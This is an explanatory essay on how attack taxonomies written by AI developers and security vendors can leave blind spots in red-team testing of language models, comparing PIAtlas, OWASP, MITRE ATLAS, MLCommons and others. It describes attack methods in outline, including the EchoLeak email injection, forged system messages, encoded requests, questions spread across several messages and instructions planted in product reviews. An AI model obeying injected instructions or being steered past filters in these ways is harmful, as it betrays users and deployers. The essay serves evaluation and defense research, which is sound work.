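# How defender-built attack taxonomies distort coverage in AI red teaming

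## What attack taxonomies are and who writes them

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by attacking it, to find its failures before others do. A bank, for example, might pay a team to spend a week trying to get other customers' balances out of its support chatbot. Red teams usually work through an attack taxonomy, an organized list of attack categories, often split into classes, techniques and sub-techniques. A very small one might have two headings, "disguised requests" and "instructions hidden in documents". Many of the lists in common use come from companies that build AI systems or sell protection for them. If a list leaves out a kind of attack that works, the teams that follow it will probably leave it out too, and the system's score won't reflect that weakness.

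The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. The term came late to AI. The hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

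Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. They argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people, tools and organizations around it, whereas traditional red teaming began by questioning the assumptions behind a plan. Collaboration also puts the developer, whose model is being tested, in a position to shape the testers' idea of what an attack is.

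### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as weapon-making instructions requested as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection is attacker text that a model obeys as an instruction when it should treat the text as data or give it lower priority than other instructions. For example, an email assistant might forward a user's files because a stranger's message included an instruction to do so.

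People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which sets out a taxonomy of prompt injections called PIAtlas, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Neither category contains the other. Someone who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has broken only the shop's rules, so this is an injection but not a jailbreak. Someone who coaxes forbidden content out of a bare model, with no application around it, has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection, because there was no trusted instruction to override. An injection is direct if the attacker types the text as the user, and indirect if the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a tool's output.

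Developers try to train their models to rank sources of instructions by authority, and injections depend on this ranking. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarize, the provider's system prompt ranks above the instructions of the business that deploys the model, which rank above the user's messages. Retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs should have no authority. An attacker who controls only a web page therefore has good reason to make its text look as if it came from a source with more authority.

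The difference also determines which tests apply to a system. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, test jailbreaks that consist of a single text message, and they exclude agents and tool use. Damianakis and Psounis exclude dedicated jailbreak benchmarks from their collection of attacks. A good result on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on the other.

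### Why testers need categories

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary V holds 100,000 tokens and the attacker's text is k = 50 tokens long, the number of possible texts is |V|^k, or (10^5)^50 = 10^250. Damianakis and Psounis use this figure to argue that no red team, human or automated, can search the space by brute force. Random sampling would produce almost nothing but useless strings, and small edits to known attacks produce texts close to those the team already knows. Even motivated people mostly fail. Of 196,196 distinct submissions to two public contests in Damianakis and Psounis's collection, 4,381 (about 2%) reached their objective.

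They argue that the problem is tractable because working injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. They expect that a tester can paraphrase one attack to get another that uses the same strategy, but will rarely arrive at a different strategy by accident. A team could then try each strategy in turn and vary the wording within it.

The evidence for this picture is partial. The two authors instructed a text encoder to represent each attack's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic, then grouped 4,663 attack templates by similarity. Agreement between the groups and the PIAtlas labels reached 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for the same encoder without the instruction. But when templates used identical techniques and came from different benchmarks, only 0.3% of pairs fell in the same group, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random,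 so much of the grouping reflects each benchmark's writing style. The authors also acknowledge that they have not shown that a search guided by categories finds attacks faster than an unguided one.

Testers need a list of attacks to decide how to divide their time, but attacks outside the list get only the time left over. A blind spot is a kind of attack that works but has no category, or has a category that no test exercises. For example, a team whose list has a dozen entries for disguised wording and none for forged system messages has a blind spot if forged system messages work.

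### Axes, coverage and success rates

Every taxonomy sorts attacks by some question, called its axis, and many mix several. One attack illustrates the choice of axis. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Damianakis and Psounis break the attack into parts. The attacker sent an email, which Copilot retrieved without the victim clicking anything. The text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier meant to catch injections missed it. The stolen data then left through an automatic image download.

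Analysts would file EchoLeak under email if they sorted by delivery route, under data theft if they sorted by the attacker's goal, and under classifier evasion if they sorted by the defense bypassed. Damianakis and Psounis sort by construction (how an injected text is written) rather than delivery (how it reaches the model). On that axis, EchoLeak is an instruction phrased as a routine step for a human reader, with a pretext added. All of these classifications are valid, but two red teams using different axes can each cover every category on their own list and still have tried quite different attacks.

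Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that testers tried or, in some studies, the share that yielded a successful attack. Even the first measure depends on which level of the taxonomy one counts. The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves, the finest level. They implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in every category, so they covered all eight categories. But they assign each attack to only one leaf, so the twelve attacks can cover at most twelve of the seventeen leaves, or 71%.

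Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack reached its goal, so it depends on which unit is counted. If a team makes twenty attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds exactly once per task, its ASR is 5% per attempt and 100% per task. The rate also depends on whether the attacker can learn. In a static benchmark, testers replay a fixed set of attacks, such as 500 saved prompts, against every system. In an adaptive attack, they revise the text in response to how the target and its defenses behave, for example by rewording a request after a refusal.

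### Developers, vendors, standards bodies and others

A defender-built taxonomy comes from a system's developer, a security vendor or someone else on the defender's side. A contest-derived taxonomy draws on attacks that many outside participants submitted in a game or competition. An incident-derived taxonomy draws on recorded attacks on deployed systems or recorded misuse of them.

Microsoft is clearly a defender, since it builds AI agents and sells security products. In April 2025 it published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, which it revised after twelve months of its own red team engagements (Microsoft, 2026). *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (Microsoft, 2025) recommends the first version both for probing systems before launch and for planning defenses, so that attacking and defending staff would work from the same categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*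 (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, classifies attacks in a grid of the attacker's target against the layer of defense that the attack gets past.

Standards bodies write taxonomies that cover more than attacks through language models' prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI 100-2 in March 2025, which classifies attacks by the attacker's objective and the capabilities the attack requires. MITRE, the nonprofit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of intruder techniques, maintains a counterpart for AI called ATLAS, which groups techniques by the tactics they serve.

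The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, is harder to classify. It publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, and the third version appeared on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The entries named in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* differ in kind, since prompt injection is an attacker's action, excessive agency is a design feature, and misinformation is an outcome.

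OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of security experts with the list. Cyber Security News reports that the project gave practitioners' votes a weight of roughly 75% and incident data 25%. The voters presumably include many people who defend systems for a living. The incident data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI, though this does not show that sponsors influence the categories.

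MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is another mixed case. MLCommons (2026) calls its method "taxonomy-first", meaning that its researchers fix the categories of jailbreak before they choose the attacks. The people who built the benchmark include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, and researchers from the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute.

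Academics have written many of the remaining lists, compiling them mostly from other people's papers. For instance, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts published jailbreaks by the reason safety training fails.

 

One of its groups, mismatched generalization, contains inputs that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, such as rare encodings. Another, competing objectives, contains inputs that make the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe.

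Contest organizers also write lists of attacks, as those behind HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-hacking competition, did when they compiled 29 techniques from the literature and contestants' submissions, before agents were common. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) applied its own academic taxonomy to a contest, sorting the dialogues of a red-teaming challenge into seven jailbreak families. One family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounted for 696 dialogues, or 51% of the total. The study also needed two labels outside these families, one for participants who got what they wanted by simply asking, and one for attacks that relied on strings optimized in advance.

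The table compares eight of these lists. The axes for NIST, HackAPrompt and ATLAS follow Damianakis and Psounis's interpretation.

| Taxonomy | Maker | Axis | Source of categories | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failure modes | Microsoft, developer and vendor | Type of failure, either new to agents or made worse by them | For the revision, the company's own red teaming | April 2025, revised June 2026 |
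| AI 100-2 | NIST, standards body | Attacker's objective and capability | A stated model of attackers | March 2025 |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, nonprofit community with vendor sponsors | Risk; within prompt injection, delivery, propagation and encoding | Practitioners' votes and incident data | August 2026 |
| Jailbreak taxonomy | MLCommons, industry consortium with academics | Mechanism that manipulates the model | A body of known attacks | February 2026 |
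| Target and technique matrix | Iyer and colleagues, security vendor | Attacker's target and defense bypassed | 932 research papers, plus 106 entries the authors added | 2026 |
| HackAPrompt | Contest organizers | Technique | Literature and contest submissions | 2023 |
| ATLAS | MITRE, nonprofit | Tactic, then technique | Accumulated techniques, alongside case studies | August 2026 release |
| PIAtlas | Damianakis and Psounis, academics | Construction | A model of how language models handle instructions, compared with public attacks | October 2026 |

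### The six classes of PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply, rather than starting from a collection of attacks. They divide the handling of an instruction into six decisions: reading the text, attributing it to a source, ranking it against other instructions, weighing the reasons given, judging the request within a situation, and choosing the form of the reply. Each decision corresponds to one part of the text, and each part defines one class of attack. They offer this as a simplified model of behavior and make no claim about what happens inside the network.

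| Class | What the attacker changes | Typical techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain command, an order to disregard earlier ones, a step slipped into the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Fake role labels, invented conversation turns, counterfeit tool results |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | Encoding, switching languages, splitting the text into pieces |
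| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claimed authority, urgency, emotional appeals |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Personas, simulations, fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A required opening, a ban on refusing, a rigid format |

Neighboring classes can look alike, and the taxonomy separates most hard cases by which part of the text the words change. An attacker who claims authority in ordinary prose is using social engineering, while one who makes the same claim through a forged system label is using structural spoofing. Assigning the model a persona is scenario framing, but a human who pretends to hold a certain job is using social engineering. Arguing a model out of a refusal is also social engineering, whereas flatly forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

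The classes apply to stretches of text, so one attack can carry several. The taxonomy also has two lower levels, with 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. To see how often each class occurs, the authors gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 templates and submissions from that collection. The first author then labeled 300 of these without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of class labels agreed at 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that a model can apply the authors' rules consistently, but weaker evidence that outsiders would classify attacks the same way, because the only human annotator had helped to create the classes.

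The six classes are provisional. A seventh would have to work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not fit as a technique within one, and recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. It would also have to be the target of a defensive measure distinct from those aimed at the other classes, so an attack mechanism would not qualify, however well it worked, until someone had devised a separate defense against it. Even this taxonomy, which two academics derived from the attacker's options, therefore reflects a little of the defender's viewpoint.

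### How 44 schemes compare

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. Damianakis and Psounis built one from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 concern how an attack is written and map to at least one of the six classes. The other 709 describe other aspects of an attack, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery route, the stage of the attack or the kind of access the attacker needs.

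These totals depend on how finely each author divides attacks into categories. A single list of forty persuasion techniques adds as many categories as eight lists of five. The totals are less useful than the differences in how schemes divide the same kinds of attack. HackAPrompt has 29 techniques, another scheme covers injections with five, and a third puts most hand-written attacks under one heading, "manual template".

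The authors also report that no category needed a seventh class, and they count this as support for the six. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they decided themselves which categories belonged on another axis, and a category placed there could not count against the six. For example, when an attack escalates gradually over several messages, they class the content of each message as social engineering and set the sequence aside as delivery, though a tester might well think the sequence is what makes the attack work.

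Structural spoofing, text disguised as trusted system formatting, is the class least often named in earlier schemes. Only 8 of the 29 schemes tabulated in the paper's main text have a category for it. MITRE ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. In its entry on prompt injection, OWASP mentions the idea only in the advice on defenses, where it warns that attackers may imitate a system for marking where text came from.

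Defenders' lists are not the only ones with this gap. In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The nine categories of player prompts that came from the game do not include structural spoofing. HackAPrompt has no class for social engineering. Damianakis and Psounis tabulate the schemes by axis and scope, not by who wrote them, so we cannot tell from the figure of 8 in 29 whether defenders miss structural spoofing more often than contest organizers or academics do. That comparison would first require deciding whether a company like Lakera counts as a defender or a contest organizer.

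## How a defense's design becomes a list of attack categories

The way a defender makes a list of attacks shows how gaps specific to defenders' lists could arise, although counts of missing categories can't show whether such gaps exist. The defender usually starts by drawing the system's parts and the paths along which text moves between them, then notes the protection at each part. The defender then counts anything that defeats one of those protections as an attack, so each protection becomes a heading on the list. Security engineers call this kind of exercise threat modeling. It is a sensible way to plan defenses, but the resulting list has no heading for an attack that defeats none of the protections in the drawing.

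### Three protections and five attacks

Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and must never explain how to misuse one. The pharmacy's engineers draw the path from the customer to the model and back. On the way in, they place an input filter, a classifier that reads each message and blocks forbidden requests. The model's developer has also trained it to refuse such requests. On the way out, the engineers place an output filter that reads each reply and blocks forbidden content. Their list of attacks therefore has three categories, one for each defense: input filter evasion, refusal bypass and output filter evasion.

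Now suppose that all five of the following attacks work.

| Attack | Why it works | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A customer encodes a forbidden question | The input filter recognizes only plain text | Input filter evasion |
| A customer claims to be a nurse in a hurry | The model accepts the excuse | Refusal bypass |
| A customer asks for the answer in an invented shorthand | The output filter does not recognize the content | Output filter evasion |
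| A customer spreads a forbidden question over ten harmless ones | Each message and each reply is harmless by itself | None |
| A seller hides an instruction in a product review | The assistant reads reviews, and no filter checks them | None |

The encoded question got past all three protections, since the customer received the answer, but the engineers file it under the input filter because they think that filter should have caught it. Another team might blame the model, which decoded the question and answered it.

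Neither filter catches the question when it is spread over ten messages. The engineers who maintain the input and output filters can point out that every message and every reply was harmless. The model never received a request that its developer had trained it to refuse. By the engineers' definition, no protection has failed, although the customer can now piece together the forbidden answer.

The engineers did not map the path that the planted review takes. They thought of text as coming from customers, but the assistant also looks up product pages, which include reviews. If the hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend the seller's brand, the reply contains nothing forbidden for the output filter to block.

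A red team can test all three categories on this list and report full coverage without trying either of the last two attacks. Once the engineers knew about this gap, they could fix it, perhaps by adding a filter that reads whole conversations, and "conversation filter evasion" would then become a fourth category. But testers needed that category before the filter was added.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teamers to join while a system is still being designed, and to ask how its components might interact in unexpected ways and how someone might corrupt the data that flows between them. A red teamer at the pharmacy would probably have asked at that stage where the product pages come from.

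Defense-based categories have advantages. If a red team reports fifteen input filter evasions, the pharmacy knows who should fix them, whereas fifteen reports of "attempts to obtain misuse advice" could be any team's responsibility. The engineers also know weak points that an outsider would have to find by trial and error. They may know that the filter reads only the first 2,000 characters of a message, or that it wasn't trained on Portuguese, and they can write a category for each weakness before the first test.

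### A matrix with a defense in every column

Iyer and colleagues, the Palo Alto Networks researchers, apply this thinking to the published research on attacks. They build a matrix of four rows and six columns and assign every type of attack to one cell. The rows are the attacker's possible targets, which they take from STRIDE, a software security checklist of six kinds of threat. They drop spoofing and repudiation (denying an action afterwards) because they think neither applies to attacks on a running model. The other four become safety bypass, system and tool hijacking, information theft, and service disruption.

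The decision not to give spoofing its own row is debatable, because attackers forge system messages to make their text look trustworthy. It is easier to defend if the rows list only attackers' goals and forgery counts as a method. Attacks that rely on forged messages would then still fall under the row for their goal, but the matrix would not show how many attacks use forgery.

Each column of the matrix is a technique, which Iyer and colleagues define by the defense that would neutralize it. The table below transposes the matrix, so each row is a technique, and gives the number of attack types in each cell.

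| Technique | Defense that would neutralize it | Safety bypass | Hijacking | Information theft | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always respects the ranking of instructions | 78 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training that withstands social manipulation | 108 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | A model that decodes every representation perfectly | 125 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
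| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound | 53 | 8 | Empty, needs two bypasses | Empty |
| Indirect injection | A model that always tells system, user and outside data apart | Empty, needs two bypasses | 45 | Empty | 4 |
| Model internals | Protections built into the architecture | 13 | Empty | 13 | 7 |

Most of these defenses are ideals. For example, no model decodes every representation perfectly. An attack can therefore have a column in the matrix long before anyone can stop it, as long as someone can describe what stopping it would involve. This makes the matrix less restrictive than the pharmacy's list, which had categories only for protections the pharmacy had installed.

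Of the 507 attack types, 333 take their column from a separate hierarchy that the researchers had already built. They assigned the other 174 one at a time by asking which layer of defense each attack gets past. GCG, a well-known method, is an automated search for meaningless strings that make a model comply. It is in the matrix under safety bypass and obfuscation because its strings get past input filters.

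A similar rule separates two of the rows. If an attack succeeds when the model writes malicious code, the target is safety bypass, and if it succeeds only when the model runs the code, the target is hijacking. Iyer and colleagues separate the two because a developer would fix safety bypass with content filtering and hijacking with access controls. They also adjusted the five attack categories in their hierarchy until each matched a distinct defensive requirement. Two attacks that work quite differently can therefore share a category if one repair would deal with both. A team planning repairs loses very little from this, but a tester who tries only one of the two attacks and marks the category as covered has missed the other.

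#### The empty cells

Five cells are empty. Iyer and colleagues explain two of them by saying that the attacker would have to get past two layers of defense at once. An attacker who plants text in a web page to make a model write something its training forbids needs the model both to treat the page as a source of instructions and to abandon its refusal. Stealing information through an image also requires two failures. Text inside the image avoids a filter that reads only text, but the model must then also obey it.

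Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that people have demonstrated these combinations, bypassing safety measures with planted text that is typically also persuasive or disguised, yet the cell is empty. When each attack type gets a single cell, a combined attack that defeats two defenses has to go under one of its parts or be left out of the count. The pharmacy's list had a similar gap, with no place for an attack that defeated neither filter.

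The researchers regard the other three empty cells as gaps in their collection of papers. One would hold attacks that steer an agent's choice of tools by altering the model's internal activity, which requires unusual access to a deployed system. Another would hold images or sounds that make a model waste computing resources. The researchers concede that their collection includes examples of this second type, such as doctored video that increases a model's output more than 200-fold, but they filed them in neighboring cells.

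The third gap, information theft through indirect injection, is the most surprising because EchoLeak was such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, about a year before the matrix appeared. Iyer and colleagues also place the data-theft tests of two public benchmarks in this cell in their audit of benchmark coverage. An empty cell may therefore mean that no one has described such an attack, or that the filing procedure put it elsewhere.

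#### Agreement about defenses and targets

It can be hard to tell which defense an attack defeated. The researchers used one AI model to classify attacks and a second to reclassify 200 of them. The two models agreed on the target for 94.5% of these attacks, but on both target and technique for only 80.5%. In 28 of the 39 disagreements, the models chose the same target but different techniques. They most often confused persuasion with obfuscation.

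We should expect some of this difference, because there are more techniques than targets and a large majority of attack types aim at safety bypass. Disagreements between two human experts who labeled 115 attacks were also more evenly split. They put 16 attacks in different cells, disagreeing only on the technique for nine and on the target for seven. The results suggest that the defense bypassed is the less reliable half of the label, though the human evidence for this is thin.

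#### What the defenders added

The vendor's viewpoint also made the list longer. About a fifth of the attack types, 106 of 507, appeared in no paper in the collection. Iyer and colleagues added them from the wider security literature or by reasoning about how a system could fail. Examples include messages hidden in audio and injections delivered through calendar invitations. The researchers also made service disruption a separate category because it threatens a system's availability rather than the content of its replies. These additions are evidence that defenders do not only narrow the range of attacks people consider.

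### Can an attack without a defense have a class?

Damianakis and Psounis define the six injection classes in PIAtlas by how the text is written, without reference to any defense. But a new class must pass four tests, and the last requires a distinct defensive measure that targets it. The existing classes all have such measures. For structural spoofing, developers can mark off untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the system's own formatting. For scenario framing, they can train a model to behave the same way inside a fiction as outside it.

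If a red team finds a new way to write injections, the attack can enter PIAtlas immediately as a technique, even if no known defense has any effect on it, as long as it changes a part of the text that already has a class in PIAtlas, such as the text's apparent source. The conditions for techniques do not mention defenses. Damianakis and Psounis require that a technique be visible in the text, change the part belonging to its class, leave the attacker's request alone, act on the model instead of on a human reader or a detector, and not duplicate an existing technique. Most new attacks would probably qualify, since they found no need for a seventh class in the 44 schemes they compared.

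Damianakis and Psounis demote a candidate to a technique if it fails either of the two tests about its mechanism. An undefended attack that works through a seventh part of the text passes both and fails only the test about defenses. The demotion rule therefore doesn't cover it, and by their own reasoning it doesn't belong inside any existing class.

This gap is unlikely to matter much in practice. The fourth test asks for a measure that targets the attack, and a measure can do that without stopping the attack. The paper accepts the widespread view that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it, so the test can hardly require a solution. Elsewhere the paper states the condition more loosely, and would add a class if attacks turned out to work through a part that none of the six existing classes covers. The requirement for three independent sources would probably delay a new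 class longer than the requirement for a defense.

Damianakis and Psounis have a reasonable motive for the fourth test. They want developers to train models against each class in turn, and a developer has nothing separate to build for a class with no countermeasure of its own. But a red team's client probably most needs to know about an attack that nobody can stop, for instance because the client may decide not to give the system access to private data.

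### When a filter and a benchmark share categories

A defense and the attacks used to test it can also share the same categories. Besides its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons runs AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives hazardous replies to a set of prompts. *AILuminate* (2025) divides these replies into twelve categories. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crimes and suicide, and five concern other harm, such as defamation and violations of privacy. The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, are hazards only in some settings. The categories describe the content a user obtains rather than the method of obtaining it, so they are closer to attackers' goals than to their techniques.

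Llama Guard is a family of classifiers from Meta that developers use to filter a model's inputs and outputs. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the company aligned the third version with the MLCommons hazard taxonomy. That version has fourteen categories, thirteen from MLCommons and one that Meta added for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that run code for a model. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, a developer page for the next version, describes the same basis. The AILuminate benchmark has twelve categories and includes election advice under specialized advice. The filter and the benchmark therefore share most of their categories.

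MLCommons wanted a shared list of categories to give industry, academia and regulators a common language. A shared list also makes it much easier for a developer to compare a filter with a benchmark, because "privacy" covers roughly the same replies in both. A filter's maker can still add a category when its own products create a new danger, as Llama Guard's extra category shows.

The disadvantage is that a hazard missing from a shared list is missing from both the filter and the test. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of its twelve hazards and none for anything else, so a system could fail badly on a thirteenth without lowering its score. The same applies to gaps in a hazard's definition. MLCommons accepts medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, and it asks annotators not to judge whether the advice is accurate. If the pharmacy's assistant recommended the wrong dose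 and told the customer to consult a doctor, the reply would be acceptable as specialized advice, and a filter trained on the same definition would let it through.

A filter that closely resembles the test can inflate a defense's score even for hazards that are on the list. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a defense whose output filter is similar to the judge, the model that grades replies, may get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 harmful replies, of which the judge can recognize 900. A filter identical to the judge blocks those 900, and the judge misses the remaining 100. Another filter also blocks 900, but its mistakes are independent of the judge's, so the judge recognizes about 90 of the 100 replies it lets through. Users see 100 harmful replies in both cases, but the system with the identical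 filter gets a perfect score.

MLCommons researchers considered Llama Guard and several similar classifiers as starting points for AILuminate's judge, which combines a number of models. They keep the final selection secret so that nobody can install the judge as a filter and earn a perfect score with a system that is not perfectly safe. The hazard categories, however, are public. Shared categories create a weaker link than a shared model, because two classifiers built on the same definitions will still disagree about many replies. The documents from Meta, NVIDIA and MLCommons show that the categories overlap, but not that any system's score is too high as a result.

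### The precedent of small pixel changes

Research on image classifiers narrowed in a similar way before language models became the main concern. In 2013, researchers reported that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many others then tried to build defenses, and most adopted the same rules for what an attacker could do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in more than fifty papers.

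Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random image x with the true label y and may add a change δ to it. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures the error, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. In the most common version, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a typical limit is 8, so the attacker may make every pixel slightly lighter or darker but may not paint over any of them.

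These rules made evaluation easy because a change that small can't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. The original label still applies, so no person has to check the altered image. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the rules. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his earlier collaborators meant them as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems.

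Real attackers rarely have a reason to follow such rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that someone would need to attack with indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. A common motivating example was subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing do try to evade automated detection, but they crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the difference.

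Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defense for a classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defense under the standard rules. When the researchers ignored the limit on the size of changes and altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried a cruder attack that required no knowledge of the model: drawing a line across the image in a random direction. Half of these attacks succeeded within about six tries.

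In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured what happens when developers train a classifier increasingly hard against the standard attack. They tested each classifier with six other attacks, including artificial fog, artificial snow and image warping. A score of 100 means the classifier does about as well as one trained specifically against the attack being tested.

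| Limit on pixel changes during training (ε) | Score against the standard attack | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, training against the one attack on the list also protected considerably against attacks that were not on it. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 increased the standard score by another 17 points but lowered the average score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A developer who looked only at the standard score would have chosen the classifier that was worse against unforeseen attacks.

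Adding a closely related attack to the training also helped little. When Kang and colleagues trained classifiers with one kind of limit, the classifiers did best against the unforeseen attacks if it applied to the total size of the change rather than the largest change to a pixel, averaging 50.7. Training on both kinds of limit took twice the computing and raised the average to 50.9. This suggests that extending a list of attacks with a near neighbor of an existing category may add very little.

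The parallel with defender-built taxonomies is only partial. Researchers settled on small pixel changes because they could measure them, and the rules did not come from how any company's product was designed. Academics with no defense to sell adopted the rules as readily as anyone else. A list can be too narrow because its makers, whether or not they were defenders, preferred attacks that were easy to score.

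Seven years after Gilmer's critique, Rando and colleagues reported that even the toy problem remained largely unsolved. They saw more value in the old rules than Gilmer did, because resistance to small changes was necessary for robustness, though not sufficient, and let researchers compare defenses numerically. They see no equivalent for language models. A limit on changes makes sense when the attacker starts from a particular image whose label must stay the same, but a language model should never produce certain content, whatever text it receives, so the attacker can write anything. Without a natural boundary around the attacks, testers need another way to decide what to try, and they rely heavily on the categories on their list.

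## How categories become tests and what the tests leave out

To test a category such as "role-play", testers have to turn it into text they can send to a system. They usually pick published attacks that fit the category, fill in a template, or have a language model write an attack for every category on the list. All of these methods leave out some attacks, even when every category has a test.

### Picking published attacks

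Maple and colleagues selected the jailbreaks in the MLCommons benchmark from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none of their own. In principle they want an attack for every leaf of their taxonomy. This release covers all eight categories, but at least five of the 17 leaves have no test. Because the team keeps the attacks secret to stop developers from training against them, outsiders can't tell which leaves are untested.

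Most published attacks have adjustable settings. The team tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 practice prompts and three models, then kept the settings that succeeded most often. If an attack produced a garbled prompt, the team replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. The category keeps its full number of prompts, but attacks that are hard to generate make up a smaller share of them.

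The team also filtered the harmful requests. It sent about 12,000 public prompts to twelve systems and kept those that at least two answered unsafely. Among these, it preferred prompts that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers then chose 24 short, direct ones for each of eleven hazards. This process excluded any request that all twelve systems refused, although those are the refusals that a jailbreak would have to defeat.

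The published results leave out one more category, "content framing and deception", because the automatic judge could not properly assess the attack for it. They therefore cover seven categories and at most 11 of the 17 leaves (65%).

The choice of attack categories strongly affected the results. Systems gave unsafe replies to 11.1% of the plain requests and 18.7% of the attacks overall. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a rigid format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and two kinds of small perturbation were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. A benchmark made only of the last four would have found little effect.

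These rates are rough because the judge misclassifies some replies. On a calibration set, it flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Its false positive rate on the benchmark must be lower, because it flagged fewer than 37.9% of all replies there. Its error rate on the benchmark is still unknown, and may differ from one kind of attack to another.

### Filling in templates

Tests for agents usually come from templates. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces, including an email account and a bank, where an agent carries out a user's task while an attacker tries to make it do something else. They paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace:

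40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

In their main experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues used the same wording for all 629 test cases, a message that tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. They chose it because it had worked well in early trials. The experiment covers 97 user tasks and 27 attackers' goals, but only one way of writing an injection. They describe fixed sets of attacks as unsatisfactory, and researchers can add a new attack by writing a function that turns a goal into text.

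Later studies also produce many test cases by recombining a smaller set of parts. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes a defense against injections, reuses AgentDojo and combines 130 task-goal pairs with seven templates, for 910 trials per model and delivery channel. The attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labeled include 2,000 from ASB, another benchmark for agents. They found that these templates repeat the same 400 tool names and change only the surrounding words, which works out to five wordings per name.

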